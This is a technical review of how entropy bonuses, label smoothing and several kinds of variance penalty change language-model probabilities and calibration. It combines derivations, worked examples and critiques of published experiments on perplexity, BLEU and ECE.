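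*On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms* (Shen, 2025) derives a similar dependence for reinforcement learning. If only one response is optimal, the bound on the reward that a model can lose includes a term equal to the entropy bonus's weight times the response length times log V. The term is smaller when more responses are optimal. In an artificial task with 100,000 possible actions, an entropy bonus helped when 10 or 15 actions were optimal but not when only one was. To address this, Shen computes entropy over a smaller set of the most likely tokens, with their probabilities rescaled to sum to 1. If that set had 20 tokens, the always-correct token in the example with β = 0.1 would return to a probability of 0.999, because the bonus would no longer raise the probabilities of the thousands of tokens outside the set.

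A large vocabulary can also limit a model's confidence, even without a regulariser. In *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing*, Huang, Lu and Zeng (2025) prove a lower bound on the entropy a model can reach. The bound rises with vocabulary size and falls with *hidden size*, the length of the internal vector from which the model computes its logits. If a small model can raise one logit at most 12 above the rest, its highest possible probability is 0.76 with 50,001 tokens and 0.39 with 256,000. Huang and colleagues conclude that label smoothing cannot help a model that is unable to become overconfident, and the same reasoning applies to an entropy bonus.

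### Label smoothing as the other direction

Label smoothing with a share α sets the target for token i to (1 − α)yᵢ + α/V. The loss at one position is then

(1 − α) × (−log p(observed token)) + α × (−(1/V) Σ log pᵢ).

The second part measures a distance from the uniform distribution u, in which every token has probability 1/V. The *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* from a distribution a to a distribution b is KL(a‖b) = Σ aᵢ log(aᵢ/bᵢ). It is zero if the two are equal and positive otherwise, and swapping a and b generally changes its value. Writing it out in both directions gives

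KL(u‖p) = −(1/V) Σ log pᵢ − log V

KL(p‖u) = log V − H(p).

Apart from constants, label smoothing adds α × KL(u‖p) to the loss, and an entropy bonus adds β × KL(p‖u). Both terms have a plus sign because they penalise moving away from the uniform distribution. Pereyra et al. make the same connection but print a minus sign in front of KL(u‖p), which must be a misprint. With a minus sign, a model could lower the loss without limit by pushing the probability of any unobserved token towards zero. Meister et al. and Huang et al. both print a plus sign.

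The two directions lead to different minima. For label smoothing, the minimum is simply the smoothed truth, pᵢ = (1 − α)qᵢ + α/V. With two outcomes and α = 0.1, a true 0.91 becomes 0.87. For a token that is always correct, the two methods compare as follows:

| Possible tokens | Entropy bonus, β = 0.1 | Label smoothing, α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.99995 | 0.95 |
| 50,001 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| 256,000 | 0.74 | 0.90 |

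Label smoothing gives the wrong tokens a fixed total probability, so their number hardly matters. As the number of outcomes rises from two to 50,001, the gap between the correct logit and the others grows from 2.9 to 13.0, which offsets the additional wrong tokens. With the entropy bonus, the gap is 1/(βp), which grows only from 10.0 to 12.3. The same α can therefore work for a small set of labels and a full vocabulary, but β needs retuning.

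Meister and colleagues prefer the entropy bonus to label smoothing because a language model ought to be able to rule some words out. Label smoothing's penalty, KL(u‖p), becomes infinite if any token has probability zero, while the entropy term stays finite. But the minimum under an entropy bonus also gives every token a positive probability, so the difference is one of degree. With a vocabulary of 50,001 tokens, an impossible token gets a probability of about 2 in a million under label smoothing with α = 0.1 and about 2 in a billion under an entropy bonus with β = 0.05.

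Yamasaki and Tanaka (2023), in *Label Smoothing is Robustification against Model Misspecification*, question the usual explanation of why smoothing helps. Since the minimum is a known function of the true probabilities, anyone can undo the smoothing with q = (p − α/V)/(1 − α), but the result can fall outside the range of valid probabilities. With two outcomes and α = 0.1, a reported probability of 0.97 would be corrected to 1.02. Yamasaki and Tanaka therefore smooth both the model's probabilities and the target in the same way before comparing them, which moves the minimum back to the true probabilities. In their experiments with a neural network, this version did better than ordinary label smoothing at both classification and probability estimation. They conclude that holding the logits down is itself harmful, and that smoothing helps because it makes the loss less sensitive to the model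 being unable to represent the truth. When the model can represent the truth, however, the smoothed loss uses data less efficiently.

A third combination only changes the temperature. The likelihood loss equals KL(q‖p) plus a constant. *Preserving Diversity in Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* shows that reversing this term too, and minimising KL(p‖q) − γH(p), gives a distribution proportional to q^(1/(1+γ)), which is the true distribution at temperature 1 + γ. With γ = 0.5, a true probability of 0.91 becomes 0.82, but an impossible token stays at zero and a certain one stays at 1. The leak into the vocabulary therefore comes from combining the entropy bonus with the likelihood loss, not from the bonus alone. Nobody can compute the reversed term directly, because it requires the true probability of whatever the model generates. The paper's method, GEM, has the same minimum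 but needs only samples of real text.

### A bonus that switches off

Pereyra and colleagues also describe a *hinge* version, which replaces −βH with β × max(0, Γ − H). The added term has the same gradient as the ordinary bonus when entropy is below the threshold Γ, and is zero above it. They wanted a term that is weak early in training, when quick learning matters, and strong near the end, when overfitting sets in. Their first trials suggested that training converged faster with the hinge, but they used the simple version for most experiments because it has one fewer hyperparameter to tune. Shen's related method for reinforcement learning raises the weight of the bonus when entropy falls below a lower limit and reduces it when entropy exceeds an upper one.

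The hinge version removes part of the distortion. If the true distribution has an entropy of at least Γ, both terms are at their minimum when the model's distribution equals the true one. For example, with two outcomes, β = 0.5 and Γ = 0.4, a true probability of 0.7 gives an entropy of 0.611, which is above Γ. The model's probability at the minimum is then 0.7, compared with 0.64 under the ordinary bonus.

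In more predictable contexts, the hinge version makes the model assign a probability of 0.86 whenever the true probability is between 0.86 and 0.97, because entropy reaches the threshold at 0.86 and the added term switches off. Within that range, the model's confidence can no longer separate safer predictions from riskier ones. The ordinary bonus shifts these probabilities too, but keeps them distinct. Lowering the hinge threshold narrows the affected range but leaves more overconfidence in place.

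### Entropy of a token and entropy of a text

These formulas all concern the distribution over the next token. A model also defines a distribution over whole texts, whose entropy is the sum of the next-token entropies at each position, averaged over texts sampled from the model. Computing an exact sum over all texts is infeasible, so Meister and colleagues approximate this entropy with the average next-token entropy on the training examples.

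An entropy bonus on single tokens, used to approximate a bonus on whole texts, can favour different probabilities. Suppose that a text can begin with token A, which allows one continuation, or token B, which allows eight equally likely ones. The entropy of the first token is highest when A and B each have probability 1/2. The entropy of the whole text is highest when B has probability 8/9, because all nine texts are then equally likely. Unlike the single-token bonus, the whole-text bonus therefore favours tokens that allow many continuations.

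A supervised bonus also acts only on human-written text, whereas a bonus in reinforcement learning acts on the model's own output. *Rethinking Entropy Regularization in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that a strong bonus in reinforcement learning turned coherent solutions into largely meaningless strings, with high entropy at nearly every position. The paper suggests a chain reaction like the one usually blamed for the upward drift of entropy in base models' text. A supervised bonus does not directly reward such a reaction, but it could start one by giving more probability to odd tokens, even while improving the average entropy on human text.

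### Stability and accuracy

A flatter distribution also changes less when the input changes. *Sensitivity-Uncertainty Alignment in Large Language Models* (Hiremath and Hiremath, 2026) states this as a lemma about a model that mixes its predictions with the uniform distribution, p′ = (1 − γ)p + γ/V. According to the lemma, mixing never increases the divergence between the predictions for a question and for a slightly reworded version of it, but it raises the model's *risk*, or expected error. At γ = 1, the model gives the uniform distribution for every input, so its predictions never change but are useless.

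The stability half of the lemma is correct, but its published proof relies on a bound that is too strong. Hiremath and Hiremath say that mixing reduces the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of KL divergence, to at most (1 − γ)² times its original value. If two predictions are each certain of a different token in a vocabulary of 50,001, their divergence is 0.693. With γ = 0.5 it falls to about 0.347, which is above the claimed maximum of 0.173. Because the divergence is convex, mixing does reduce it to at most 1 − γ times its original value, which is enough for the lemma.

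Whether mixing a model's output distribution with a uniform one lowers accuracy depends on how the program chooses its answers. If the program always takes the most likely token, accuracy does not change, because uniform mixing preserves the ranking. If it samples, mixing can lower accuracy. For example, a correct token's probability drops from 0.8 to 0.72 when γ, the weight on the uniform distribution, is 0.1 and the vocabulary is large. Hiremath and Hiremath define risk under the model's own distribution, as the chance that a sampled answer differs from the model's top choice, so mixing raises their risk figure whether or not the top choice is right.

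## What a variance term does, and which variance is meant

A *variance penalty* can apply to at least four different quantities, whereas an entropy term always applies to the same one. Some variance penalties flatten the model's distributions and others sharpen them, so the effect of a term written only as "γ × variance" is unclear. In the table, V is the vocabulary size, uₜ is the surprisal of the t-th token in a text of n tokens, and μ is the average of those surprisals. The values are for the four-city example about Australia.

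| Variance of what | Formula | Value | Main effect of a penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities across the vocabulary | Σpᵢ²/V − 1/V² | 0.023 | Flattens |
| Surprisals of the observed tokens in a text | (1/n) Σ(uₜ − μ)² | needs a whole text | Gives surprising tokens more weight |
| Surprisal under the model's own distribution | Σpᵢ(−log pᵢ − H)² | 0.330 | Flattens flat distributions, sharpens sharp ones |
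| Repeated samples from one distribution | 1 − Σpᵢ² | 0.656 | Sharpens |

Gradients, minima and worked numbers below that name no source are derivations, and no experiment has tested them.

### Probabilities across the vocabulary

Probabilities sum to 1, so their average is always 1/V and their variance is

(1/V) Σ(pᵢ − 1/V)² = Σpᵢ²/V − 1/V².

Only Σpᵢ² depends on the model. It is 1 when one token has all the probability and 1/V when all tokens are equally likely, so penalising it rewards spreading probability out, as an entropy bonus does. With c = γ/V, the gradient of the penalty on logit i is

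2c × pᵢ(pᵢ − Σpⱼ²).

The penalty therefore lowers the logits of tokens with probability above Σpⱼ², which is 0.344 in the example. The entropy bonus has a threshold of 0.297 there, and only "Canberra" is above either threshold. The two terms also have similar effects on where the loss is lowest. With two outcomes and c = 0.5, the penalized loss is lowest when the model assigns probability 0.80 to an outcome that happens 90% of the time. With an entropy bonus of β = 0.5 instead, the minimum is at 0.80 for an outcome that happens 91% of the time. Adding this variance penalty to a loss that already has an entropy bonus therefore mostly duplicates the bonus.

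The variance is also tiny when the vocabulary is large. With 50,001 tokens it cannot exceed 0.00002, so a weight of γ = 1 has practically no effect, and c = 0.5 requires a γ of about 25,000. Summing the squared deviations instead of averaging them makes the term 50,001 times larger, though the two formulas look almost the same.

The two terms treat rare tokens differently. As a token's probability shrinks, the ratio of the entropy bonus's upward push to the likelihood gradient grows without limit, whereas for the quadratic term this ratio never exceeds 2c. If c is at most 0.5, the loss with the quadratic term is lowest when tokens that are never correct get a probability of 0 and tokens that are always correct get a probability of 1, whatever the vocabulary size. If c is above 0.5, a token that is always correct gets only about 1/√(2c), which is 0.71 at c = 1.

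### The same term in the Brier score

The Brier score for a single confidence has a counterpart for a whole output distribution. If y is the observed token, the score is

1 − 2p_y + Σpᵢ².

The Brier score also contains the quadratic term Σpᵢ², yet it is a proper scoring rule. If the true probabilities are q, its expected value is Σ(pᵢ − qᵢ)² plus a constant, which is lowest when p equals q. The −2p_y term favours concentrating probability on likely tokens, and Σpᵢ² offsets this just enough to keep the minimum at q. The likelihood loss already has its minimum at q, so adding only Σpᵢ² moves the minimum towards flatter distributions. Adding a positive multiple of the Brier score would leave the minimum at q, because the sum of two proper scoring rules is proper.

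Shao and colleagues trained text generators with the Brier score applied to each token. On two translation datasets and one summarisation dataset, models trained from scratch with it learned more slowly and ended up worse than those trained with the likelihood loss. One possible reason is that the Brier score's gradient on the observed token's logit, −2p_y(1 − 2p_y + Σpᵢ²), vanishes as that token's probability, p_y, approaches zero. At the start of training, with 32,000 equally likely tokens, the gradient is about 0.00006 in size, compared with nearly 1 for the likelihood loss. Shao and colleagues also point to the likelihood loss's larger early gradients, and add that they used training settings chosen for that loss.

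Fine-tuning gave the opposite result. When LLaMA-7B and LLaMA-13B were fine-tuned to follow instructions, replacing the likelihood loss with the Brier score raised BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations. Averaged over four translation directions, BLEU rose from 17.6 to 20.9 for the smaller model and from 20.7 to 22.4 for the larger. In a separate experiment with a smaller translation model, Brier fine-tuning improved BLEU but made the likelihood loss on test data much worse. Two proper scoring rules can therefore produce different trained models even though they share an ideal minimum. These experiments measured text quality, so they do not establish whether the Brier score improves a language model's calibration.

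The Brier score is also insensitive to small probabilities. In an example from the same paper, the target gives one label 0.901 and each of 99 others 0.001. A model that gives the 99 labels zero probability has an infinite likelihood loss, but its expected Brier score, where higher is better, is 0.802, only slightly below the 0.812 of a model that matches the target. More recently, *Continued Training of Continuous Language Flows with Token Identity Squared Supervision* (2026) applies a squared score to text generators that work with continuous vectors.

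### Surprisal across a text

Wei and colleagues penalise the variance of the observed tokens' surprisals. Surprisals of 0.1, 0.1 and 4.0 have a variance of 3.38, while three surprisals of 1.4 have the same average and a variance of 0. The penalty is therefore lower for a model that gives all three tokens a probability of 0.25 than for one that gives two of them 0.90 and the third 0.02.

If both terms are averages over tokens, the penalty multiplies each token's likelihood gradient by

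1 + 2γ(uₜ − μ).

*Do We Need to Penalize Variance of Losses* (Lin, Yao and colleagues, 2022) derives this weight with the opposite sign, for a loss that rewards variance between training examples. A variance penalty gives surprising tokens more weight and predictable ones less. With γ = 0.05, the weights in the example are 0.87 for each of the two easy tokens and 1.26 for the hard one. With γ = 0.5, they are −0.3 and 3.6.

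A token's weight is negative when its surprisal is below the text's average by more than 1/(2γ). A negative weight reverses the likelihood gradient, so training makes the token less probable even though it is correct. For example, if the average is 3 nats and γ is 0.25, the weight is negative for surprisals below 1 nat, and training moves a token that is always correct towards a probability of 0.37.

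With Wei and colleagues' weights of 0.006 to 0.05, the required gap is 10 to 83 nats. Surprisal cannot be negative, so a reversal would need an average surprisal above 10 nats, or a perplexity above 22,000, which is far worse than their trained models' perplexity. As printed, their loss also sums the likelihood over tokens but averages the variance, which would weaken the penalty further. Their small improvements in perplexity are therefore evidence about mild reweighting, but little evidence about larger weights.

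Even without a reversal, the penalty moves the minimum away from the true probabilities. Shao and colleagues cite a theorem that the likelihood loss is, apart from scaling and constants, the only proper rule that depends solely on the probability of the observed outcome. If the text's average surprisal is held fixed, the surprisal penalty also depends solely on that probability, so adding it breaks the rule. The minimum is then

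pᵢ ∝ qᵢ[1 + 2γ(−log pᵢ − μ)].

Less probable tokens have larger weights, so this distribution is flatter than the true one as long as the weights are positive. In a two-outcome example with μ = 1.4 and γ = 0.1, a true probability of 0.90 becomes 0.86.

This flattening occurs only when the training data contains more than one continuation of a context. A model that has memorised its training text gives every observed token a surprisal of 0, which minimises both the likelihood loss and the variance. The variance penalty may change how a network reaches that minimum, but once there it does not prevent the overconfidence that comes from fitting a finite sample. An entropy bonus does counter this overconfidence, because a model that has memorised the text has zero entropy at every position and so receives no bonus.

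### Why some tokens should be surprising

In "Ada Lovelace was born on 10 December 1815", the words "was born on" are easy to predict, but the date is not. A model that knows nothing about Lovelace should treat the 365 possible birthdays as about equally likely, which gives a surprisal of 5.9 nats. Similarly, when the vocabulary splits a rare surname into several tokens, the beginning may be very surprising and the rest almost certain.

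*The Stable Entropy Hypothesis and Entropy-Aware Decoding* (2023) reports that a language model's entropy varies greatly from position to position, and suggests function words, fixed phrases, multi-token words, abbreviations and punctuation as causes. It smooths the entropy over neighbouring positions before comparing texts, so "stable" entropy can still change sharply from one token to the next. A penalty on the raw surprisals makes no allowance for such changes. Wei and colleagues also tried penalising squared differences between neighbouring surprisals. This penalty would be largest in places such as within a rare name.

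The penalty is based on a psycholinguistic hypothesis that speakers choose words that spread information evenly. In Wei and colleagues' example, many speakers prefer "My boss confirmed that we are crazy" to the same sentence without "that". Without "that", the word "we" both marks the start of a new clause and supplies its subject. Adding "that" spreads this information over two words. During training, however, the text is fixed, so the model can reduce the variance only by changing its probabilities. Speakers' preference for evenness therefore does not by itself justify forcing the model's estimates to be even.

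A standard argument for penalising the variance of losses is that lower variance brings the average loss on a finite sample closer to its expected value, which should reduce estimation error. Lin, Yao and colleagues (2026) give this argument in the journal version of their paper, but they found the reverse in experiments where some training labels were wrong. Networks tend to learn correct labels first, so the examples that still have high loss are disproportionately mislabelled, and a variance penalty directs training towards them. In a test with 20% wrong labels, the penalty made the loss on those labels fall quickly.

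Rewarding variance improved accuracy instead. On CIFAR-100 with 20% of labels changed at random, it raised the accuracy of one noise-correction method from 59.7% to 68.2%. When each wrong label came from one particular neighbouring class, accuracy rose only from 62.5% to 62.8%. These experiments used image classifiers, and the main results concern accuracy rather than calibration, but the same weighting formula applies to text. A misprint, a false date and a true but obscure fact can all have high surprisal, and a surprisal-variance penalty increases the pressure to memorise each of them.

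### Surprisal at one position

The variance of surprisal can also be taken over the model's own distribution at a single position, without using the observed token. *Analysis and applications of the residual varentropy of random lifetimes* (2020) uses the name *varentropy* for this quantity:

Σpᵢ(−log pᵢ − H)² = Σpᵢ(log pᵢ)² − H².

Varentropy is zero whenever all tokens with positive probability are equally likely. This includes cases where the model puts all its probability on one token, splits it equally between two, or spreads it uniformly over the whole vocabulary. Low varentropy therefore can't be used to tell whether the model is confident.

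Varentropy is the variance of surprisal within the distribution at a single position, so unlike the variance across a text, it excludes differences between positions. Suppose half the positions in a text are certain and the other half are choices among 365 equally likely days. Varentropy is zero everywhere, but the variance of the observed surprisals is 8.7. If tokens come from the model's distribution, the variance across a long text is roughly the average varentropy plus the variance of entropy between positions. The second part reflects real differences in how predictable the positions are, and a varentropy penalty does not act on it.

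Reeb and Wolf (2013), in *Tight bound on relative entropy by entropy difference*, prove that the varentropy of a distribution over V tokens is always below ¼ log²(V − 1) + 1, which is 30.3 for 50,001 tokens. With that many tokens, the distribution with the highest varentropy gives one token a probability of about 0.59 and divides the rest equally among the others.

A penalty pushes the model away from that worst case in either direction. Let sᵢ = −log pᵢ − H be the amount by which a token's surprisal exceeds the average. The gradient on logit i is then

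pᵢ(sᵢ² − 2sᵢ − varentropy).

In the Australian example, the gradient for "Canberra" is +0.490, so the penalty lowers its probability. If "Canberra" instead has a probability of 0.97 and the other cities have 0.01 each, the gradient is −0.306 and the penalty raises its probability. With two possible tokens, the turning point is at 0.917. The penalty moves predictions above this point towards certainty and those below it towards an even split, whatever the true frequency.

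Reeb and Wolf also show that varentropy equals a physical system's heat capacity, which measures how much its energy changes with temperature. Likewise, a language model's varentropy is the rate at which its entropy rises with the logarithm of the temperature. In the example, raising the temperature by 1% raises entropy by about 0.0033 nats. A penalty that lowers varentropy therefore makes entropy less sensitive to small temperature changes.

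### Repeated runs and sampled answers

The variance across repeated runs measures how much a model's outputs differ for the same input. A program can produce these runs by randomly switching off parts of the network each time, or by drawing several answers from an unchanged model. If run k assigns probability pₖ to a given answer, the variance over K runs is (1/K) Σ(pₖ − p̄)², where p̄ is the average probability.

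Seo, Seo and Han (2018), in *Learning for Single-Shot Confidence Calibration in Deep Neural Networks through Stochastic Inferences*, used such a variance to calibrate image classifiers. They found that images with more variable predictions also had lower accuracy. Their loss for image i, averaged over five random runs, is

(1 − αᵢ) × likelihood loss + αᵢ × KL(u‖p),

where αᵢ is the variance scaled to between 0 and 1, and u is the uniform distribution. This is label smoothing with a separate share for each image. The loss does not penalise the variance itself, but uses it to decide which predictions to flatten. The paper describes αᵢ as an average Bhattacharyya coefficient, a measure that equals 1 when two distributions are identical. Since αᵢ is meant to grow with disagreement, it was presumably one minus that figure.

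Seo and colleagues tested four network designs on CIFAR-100 and on Tiny ImageNet, which has small images in 200 categories. The method lowered ECE in seven of the eight cases, with the largest drop from 0.346 to 0.053. In the eighth, ECE rose from 0.020 to 0.025. Accuracy improved in all eight by 0.1 to 2.0 percentage points. They attribute this partly to training on several random runs at once.

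Comparing the variance-weighted loss with fixed amounts of flattening helps show what the variance contributes. Seo and colleagues tried five fixed weights and reported the best ECE that any of them achieved on the test images. The variance-weighted loss beat that best result in four of the eight comparisons, tied in one and did worse in three. Its clearest advantage was that it required no search for the right weight. Temperature scaling, fitted on a tenth of the training images, gave lower ECE in six cases, but the networks then had less training data and were less accurate.

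A loss that directly penalises disagreement between samples would sharpen the distribution. Suppose one draws single tokens and records for each possible token whether it came up. If token i has probability pᵢ, its record has variance pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), and the variances add up to 1 − Σpᵢ². Penalising this total is the same as rewarding Σpᵢ², which is the exact opposite of penalising variance across the vocabulary. A model can reduce the disagreement to zero by giving the same wrong answer every time. Disagreement may still be useful for detecting errors, which is a reason to measure it rather than penalise it in training.

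### The closest existing combination

*MaxEnt Loss* (Neo, Winkler and Chen, 2024) combines an entropy-related term with constraints on a mean and a variance. It starts from focal loss with an exponent of 1, which for an observed class y equals −log p_y + p_y log p_y. The second term is only the observed class's share of the negative entropy, but the derivation treats it as the whole.

The mean and variance are those of the class number. For ten equally common classes numbered 0 to 9, they are 4.5 and 8.25. The constraints are meant to keep the mean and variance of the model's predictions near their values in the training data, overall and for each class, so the target variance is usually not zero. A numerical procedure chooses the constraints' weights before training. However, the loss in the printed formula subtracts the targets as constants, which have no gradient, so the added terms push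 the mean and variance in a fixed direction instead of towards their targets. The formula alone therefore does not explain how training enforces the constraints.

They tested the loss on images that differed from the training data, either through artificial corruption or because they came from new places, such as different hospitals or camera sites. The figures are ECE in per cent, without temperature scaling:

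| Test data | Likelihood loss | Focal loss | With mean | With variance | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 14.5 | 9.3 | 8.7 | 8.9 | 11.5 |
| Corrupted CIFAR-100 | 10.2 | 8.8 | 6.3 | 8.6 | 7.3 |
| Corrupted Tiny ImageNet | 15.7 | 13.9 | 10.2 | 9.4 | 10.5 |
| Tissue slides | 15.5 | 12.4 | 12.3 | 11.9 | 8.3 |
| Wildlife cameras | 30.6 | 20.8 | 20.0 | 25.0 | 19.4 |
| Satellite images | 39.8 | 33.1 | 5.6 | 4.6 | 8.5 |

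All three versions had lower ECE than the likelihood loss, but using both constraints gave the lowest ECE of the three on only two datasets and the highest on three. Adding the variance constraint alone made focal loss worse on the wildlife images. Accuracy was mostly similar, but it fell on corrupted Tiny ImageNet from 25.2% with the likelihood loss to 22.6% with both constraints. Temperature scaling afterwards reduced the ECE of the version with both constraints on five of the six datasets, so a good deal of correctable error had remained.

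The design does not transfer directly to text because the numbers assigned to tokens are arbitrary. Renumbering the tokens would change the mean and variance of those numbers without changing the model's predictions.

### When entropy and variance terms work together

No published experiment on text generation appears to combine an entropy term with any of these four variances, but the gradients of the two terms determine when they would push in the same direction.

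An entropy bonus and a penalty on variance across the vocabulary both flatten the distribution, so they always reinforce each other. A penalty on disagreement between samples opposes the bonus. A varentropy penalty can do either, depending on how confident the model already is. When "Canberra" has a probability of 0.5, an entropy bonus contributes +0.260 to its gradient and a varentropy penalty contributes +0.490, each with weight 1, so both lower the probability. At 0.97, the bonus contributes +0.133 and the penalty −0.306. The penalty then more than cancels the bonus, although the bonus is meant to restrain such confident predictions.

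The interaction also depends on the observed token when the variance term uses the variance of surprisal across a text. The next table gives contributions to that token's logit gradient for β = γ = 0.1 and an average surprisal of 1.4. Negative contributions raise the token's probability.

| Observed token | Likelihood loss | Entropy bonus | Variance penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability 0.905, one alternative | −0.095 | +0.019 | +0.025 |
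| Probability 0.018, one strong favourite | −0.982 | −0.007 | −0.510 |
| Probability 0.1, 900 alternatives at 0.001 | −0.900 | +0.041 | −0.162 |

For the easy token, both terms weaken the push towards certainty. Both also raise the probability of a token that the model confidently failed to predict, which helps if the token was correct and harms if it was a data error. They conflict in the last case, which is like predicting a date that the model has partly memorised. The variance penalty strengthens memorisation of the observed date, while the entropy bonus works against making the leading candidate more probable.

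These directions assume an entropy bonus. With an entropy penalty, such as the one Dhanakshirur and colleagues use, every number in the entropy column changes sign. A surprisal-variance penalty would then partly undo the sharpening of easy tokens and add to the sharpening of half-remembered ones. An experiment on the combined loss would therefore need to vary the two weights separately. It would also need to report results for predictable and surprising tokens separately, because opposite effects could cancel in an average over all tokens.

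## Training experiments that measured fit and text quality

Since 2017, several studies have trained text-generating models with and without an entropy or variance term. They measured perplexity, translation quality or the variety of the output, but not calibration. Perplexity comes closest to measuring calibration because it is based on a proper scoring rule. But it also falls when a model gets better at telling likely words from unlikely ones, so lower perplexity alone does not mean better calibration.

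### Perplexity with an entropy bonus

In 2017, Pereyra and colleagues trained a word-level LSTM language model on the Penn Treebank, a small collection of newspaper text. LSTMs are recurrent networks, which Transformers have since largely replaced. Perplexity on the test text was 78.4 without an output regulariser, 76.6 with label smoothing and 74.7 with an entropy bonus. They took the 78.4 from an earlier paper whose settings they copied, and they report one figure per method, so some of the difference may be chance variation between training runs.

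In *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse* (2026), Rohan Mahapatra trained four copies of a 410-million-parameter Transformer from scratch with different entropy weights. Each copy was trained on about 26 billion tokens and then generated 1,000 texts. Mahapatra counted 24 stylistic features in these texts, such as semicolons, bullet points and the phrase "in conclusion", and divided each feature's frequency by its frequency in human-written training text. An average ratio of 1 is meant to indicate a human-like style. The predicted perplexities in the table were calculated for this report.

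| Weight β | Perplexity | Predicted perplexity | Distinct four-word sequences | Average style ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 48.4 | 48.4 | 28% | 0.63 |
| 0.1 | 53.6 | 50 | 41% | 0.96 |
| 1 | 239.3 | 264 | 70% | 2.16 |
| 5 | 786.5 | 967 | 80% | 0.78 |

The prediction assumes that every context has k equally likely next tokens, with k set to the perplexity without a bonus, and that the other tokens in a vocabulary of V = 50,000 never occur. Balancing the likelihood loss against the bonus then gives a perplexity of k × βx, where x solves βx = 1 + (V/k − 1)e^(−x). Real text is much less regular, but the prediction is close enough to suggest that the bonus moved probability onto implausible tokens, as expected from the theory.

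Mahapatra concludes that only strong regularisation works and recommends β = 5. The table instead supports β = 0.1, which brought the style ratio within 0.04 of the target with only a small increase in perplexity. Errors can also cancel out in the average ratio. At β = 5, the model used "robust" 4.6 times as often as the training text and never used several other features. The rise in distinct sequences is not good evidence of quality either, because randomly chosen words rarely repeat a sequence. Mahapatra attributes the high perplexity to greater diversity, but reports no quality ratings that would rule out incoherent text.

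In 2017, Pereyra and colleagues found that a weight of 2.0 worked best on the Penn Treebank. With that dataset's usual vocabulary of 10,000 words, the same calculation gives a predicted perplexity of about 500, far above the 74.7 they measured. Their network therefore cannot have been near the minimum of the loss as printed. Their code may have scaled the entropy term differently, for example by averaging one term and summing the other, or training may have stopped well short of the minimum. In either case, using their weight in another program could seriously damage the model.

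### Translation quality

Pereyra and colleagues also tested the entropy bonus on English-to-German translation, with and without *dropout*, a regulariser that switches off random parts of the network during training. Without dropout, the bonus raised BLEU from 21.24 to 22.52, and label smoothing raised it to 22.42. Dropout alone reached 23.41. Adding the bonus to dropout gave 23.4, and adding label smoothing instead gave 23.52. The bonus seems to have prevented much of the same overfitting as dropout. However, they tried only three weights for the bonus (0.5, 2.5 and 4.5).

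In one speech-recognition experiment, the entropy bonus lowered the word error rate from 14.2% to 12.7%, while label smoothing lowered it to 11.3%. Both methods required blocking tokens that never appeared as labels, such as the start-of-sequence token. This fits the prediction that both methods give some probability to tokens that are never correct.

Meister and colleagues searched more finely in 2020. They defined a family of regularisers that includes both methods as limiting cases:

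J_α = [H((1 − α)u + αp) − (1 − α)H(u) − αH(p)] / (α(1 − α))

Here u is again the uniform distribution and p the model's. J_α approaches the entropy bonus's KL(p‖u) as α approaches 0, and label smoothing's KL(u‖p) as α approaches 1. They trained Transformers on four translation tasks and measured BLEU:

| Task | No regulariser | Label smoothing, usual share of 0.1 | Label smoothing, tuned | Entropy bonus, tuned | Intermediate α, tuned |
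|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German–English, news | 31.1 | 31.3 | 31.7 | 31.6 | 32.0 |
| German–English, talks | 35.7 | 36.9 | 37.2 | 37.5 | 37.5 |
| French–English, talks | 35.2 | 36.5 | 37.5 | 37.4 | 37.6 |
| Japanese–English, talks | 13.8 | 15.2 | 16.2 | 15.9 | 15.9 |

Once tuned, the regularisers differ by at most 0.4 points on any task, which is why Meister and colleagues say there is nothing special about label smoothing. When they fine-tuned a summarisation model, three regularisers also gave similar results. Entropy was 19 to 20% of the maximum, and ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with human summaries, was 40.8 to 40.9, compared with 40.5 without a regulariser.

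They conclude that the trained model's entropy matters more than the choice of regulariser. BLEU first rose and then fell as entropy increased, and the curve had a similar shape for every α. Normalised mutual information, which is 0 when two quantities are unrelated, was about 0.25 between entropy and BLEU and about 0.05 between α and BLEU. Entropy was therefore the better predictor, but 0.25 is weak support for their claim that it explains performance "largely".

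The choice of regulariser, set by α, still made some difference at equal entropy, according to a statistical test. BLEU began to decline at a lower entropy for regularisers close to label smoothing, and these regularisers also worked well over a narrower range of weights. In models with the same entropy, 54% of words had a probability below e⁻¹⁰ (about 0.00005) with the entropy bonus, compared with 38% with label smoothing.

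These improvements in BLEU are poor evidence about calibration. As entropy rose, the models gave human reference translations lower probability and ranked their words lower, even where BLEU improved. The usual way of producing translations helps explain how both can happen. *Beam search* keeps a few of the most likely partial translations at each step, so the many unlikely words that a flatter distribution favours rarely get into the output. Meister and colleagues compared it with random sampling for one task, grouping models by entropy as a share of the maximum:

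| Entropy | BLEU, beam search with five candidates | BLEU, random sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Below 30% | 34.3 | 26.0 |
| 30–45% | 35.0 | 15.2 |
| 45–60% | 35.1 | 11.3 |
| 60–75% | 34.9 | 5.1 |
| Above 75% | 34.6 | 1.5 |

Meister and colleagues suggest that entropy regularisation brings a model's probabilities closer to the true ones. They cite higher BLEU scores and an increase in the reference translation's probability relative to that of the model's top choice. But flattening any distribution narrows the gap between its likely and unlikely outcomes, so this relative increase would occur even if the new probabilities were less accurate.

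### A variance penalty in ten languages

The main direct test of a variance penalty on a language model is the 2021 study by Wei and colleagues. They trained six-layer Transformers on parliamentary debates or Wikipedia articles in ten languages, with 4 to 59 million training tokens each. They penalised surprisal variance in some models and differences in surprisal between neighbouring tokens in others. For each dataset, they tried seven penalty weights around 0.01 and kept the one that gave the lowest loss on held-out text.

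The variance penalty lowered test perplexity in all ten languages, and the change was statistically significant in nine. The improvements were small, ranging from 0.4 to 2.5%. Perplexity fell from 21.34 to 21.08 in English and from 80.48 to 78.40 in Tagalog. The penalty also had a slight advantage because its result was the best of seven trained models, while the baseline was trained only once. That could account for part of the smallest gains, though Wei and colleagues add that a weight of 0.01 almost always helped.

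The penalty helped more on smaller datasets. It lowered perplexity from 49.70 to 48.25 on 17 million tokens of English, and from 29.89 to 29.58 on 103 million tokens, where the change was not statistically significant. Current language models train on trillions of tokens, so these results are weak evidence about whether the penalty would help in pretraining today. Fine-tuning on a small dataset is closer to these experiments, but Wei and colleagues did not test it.

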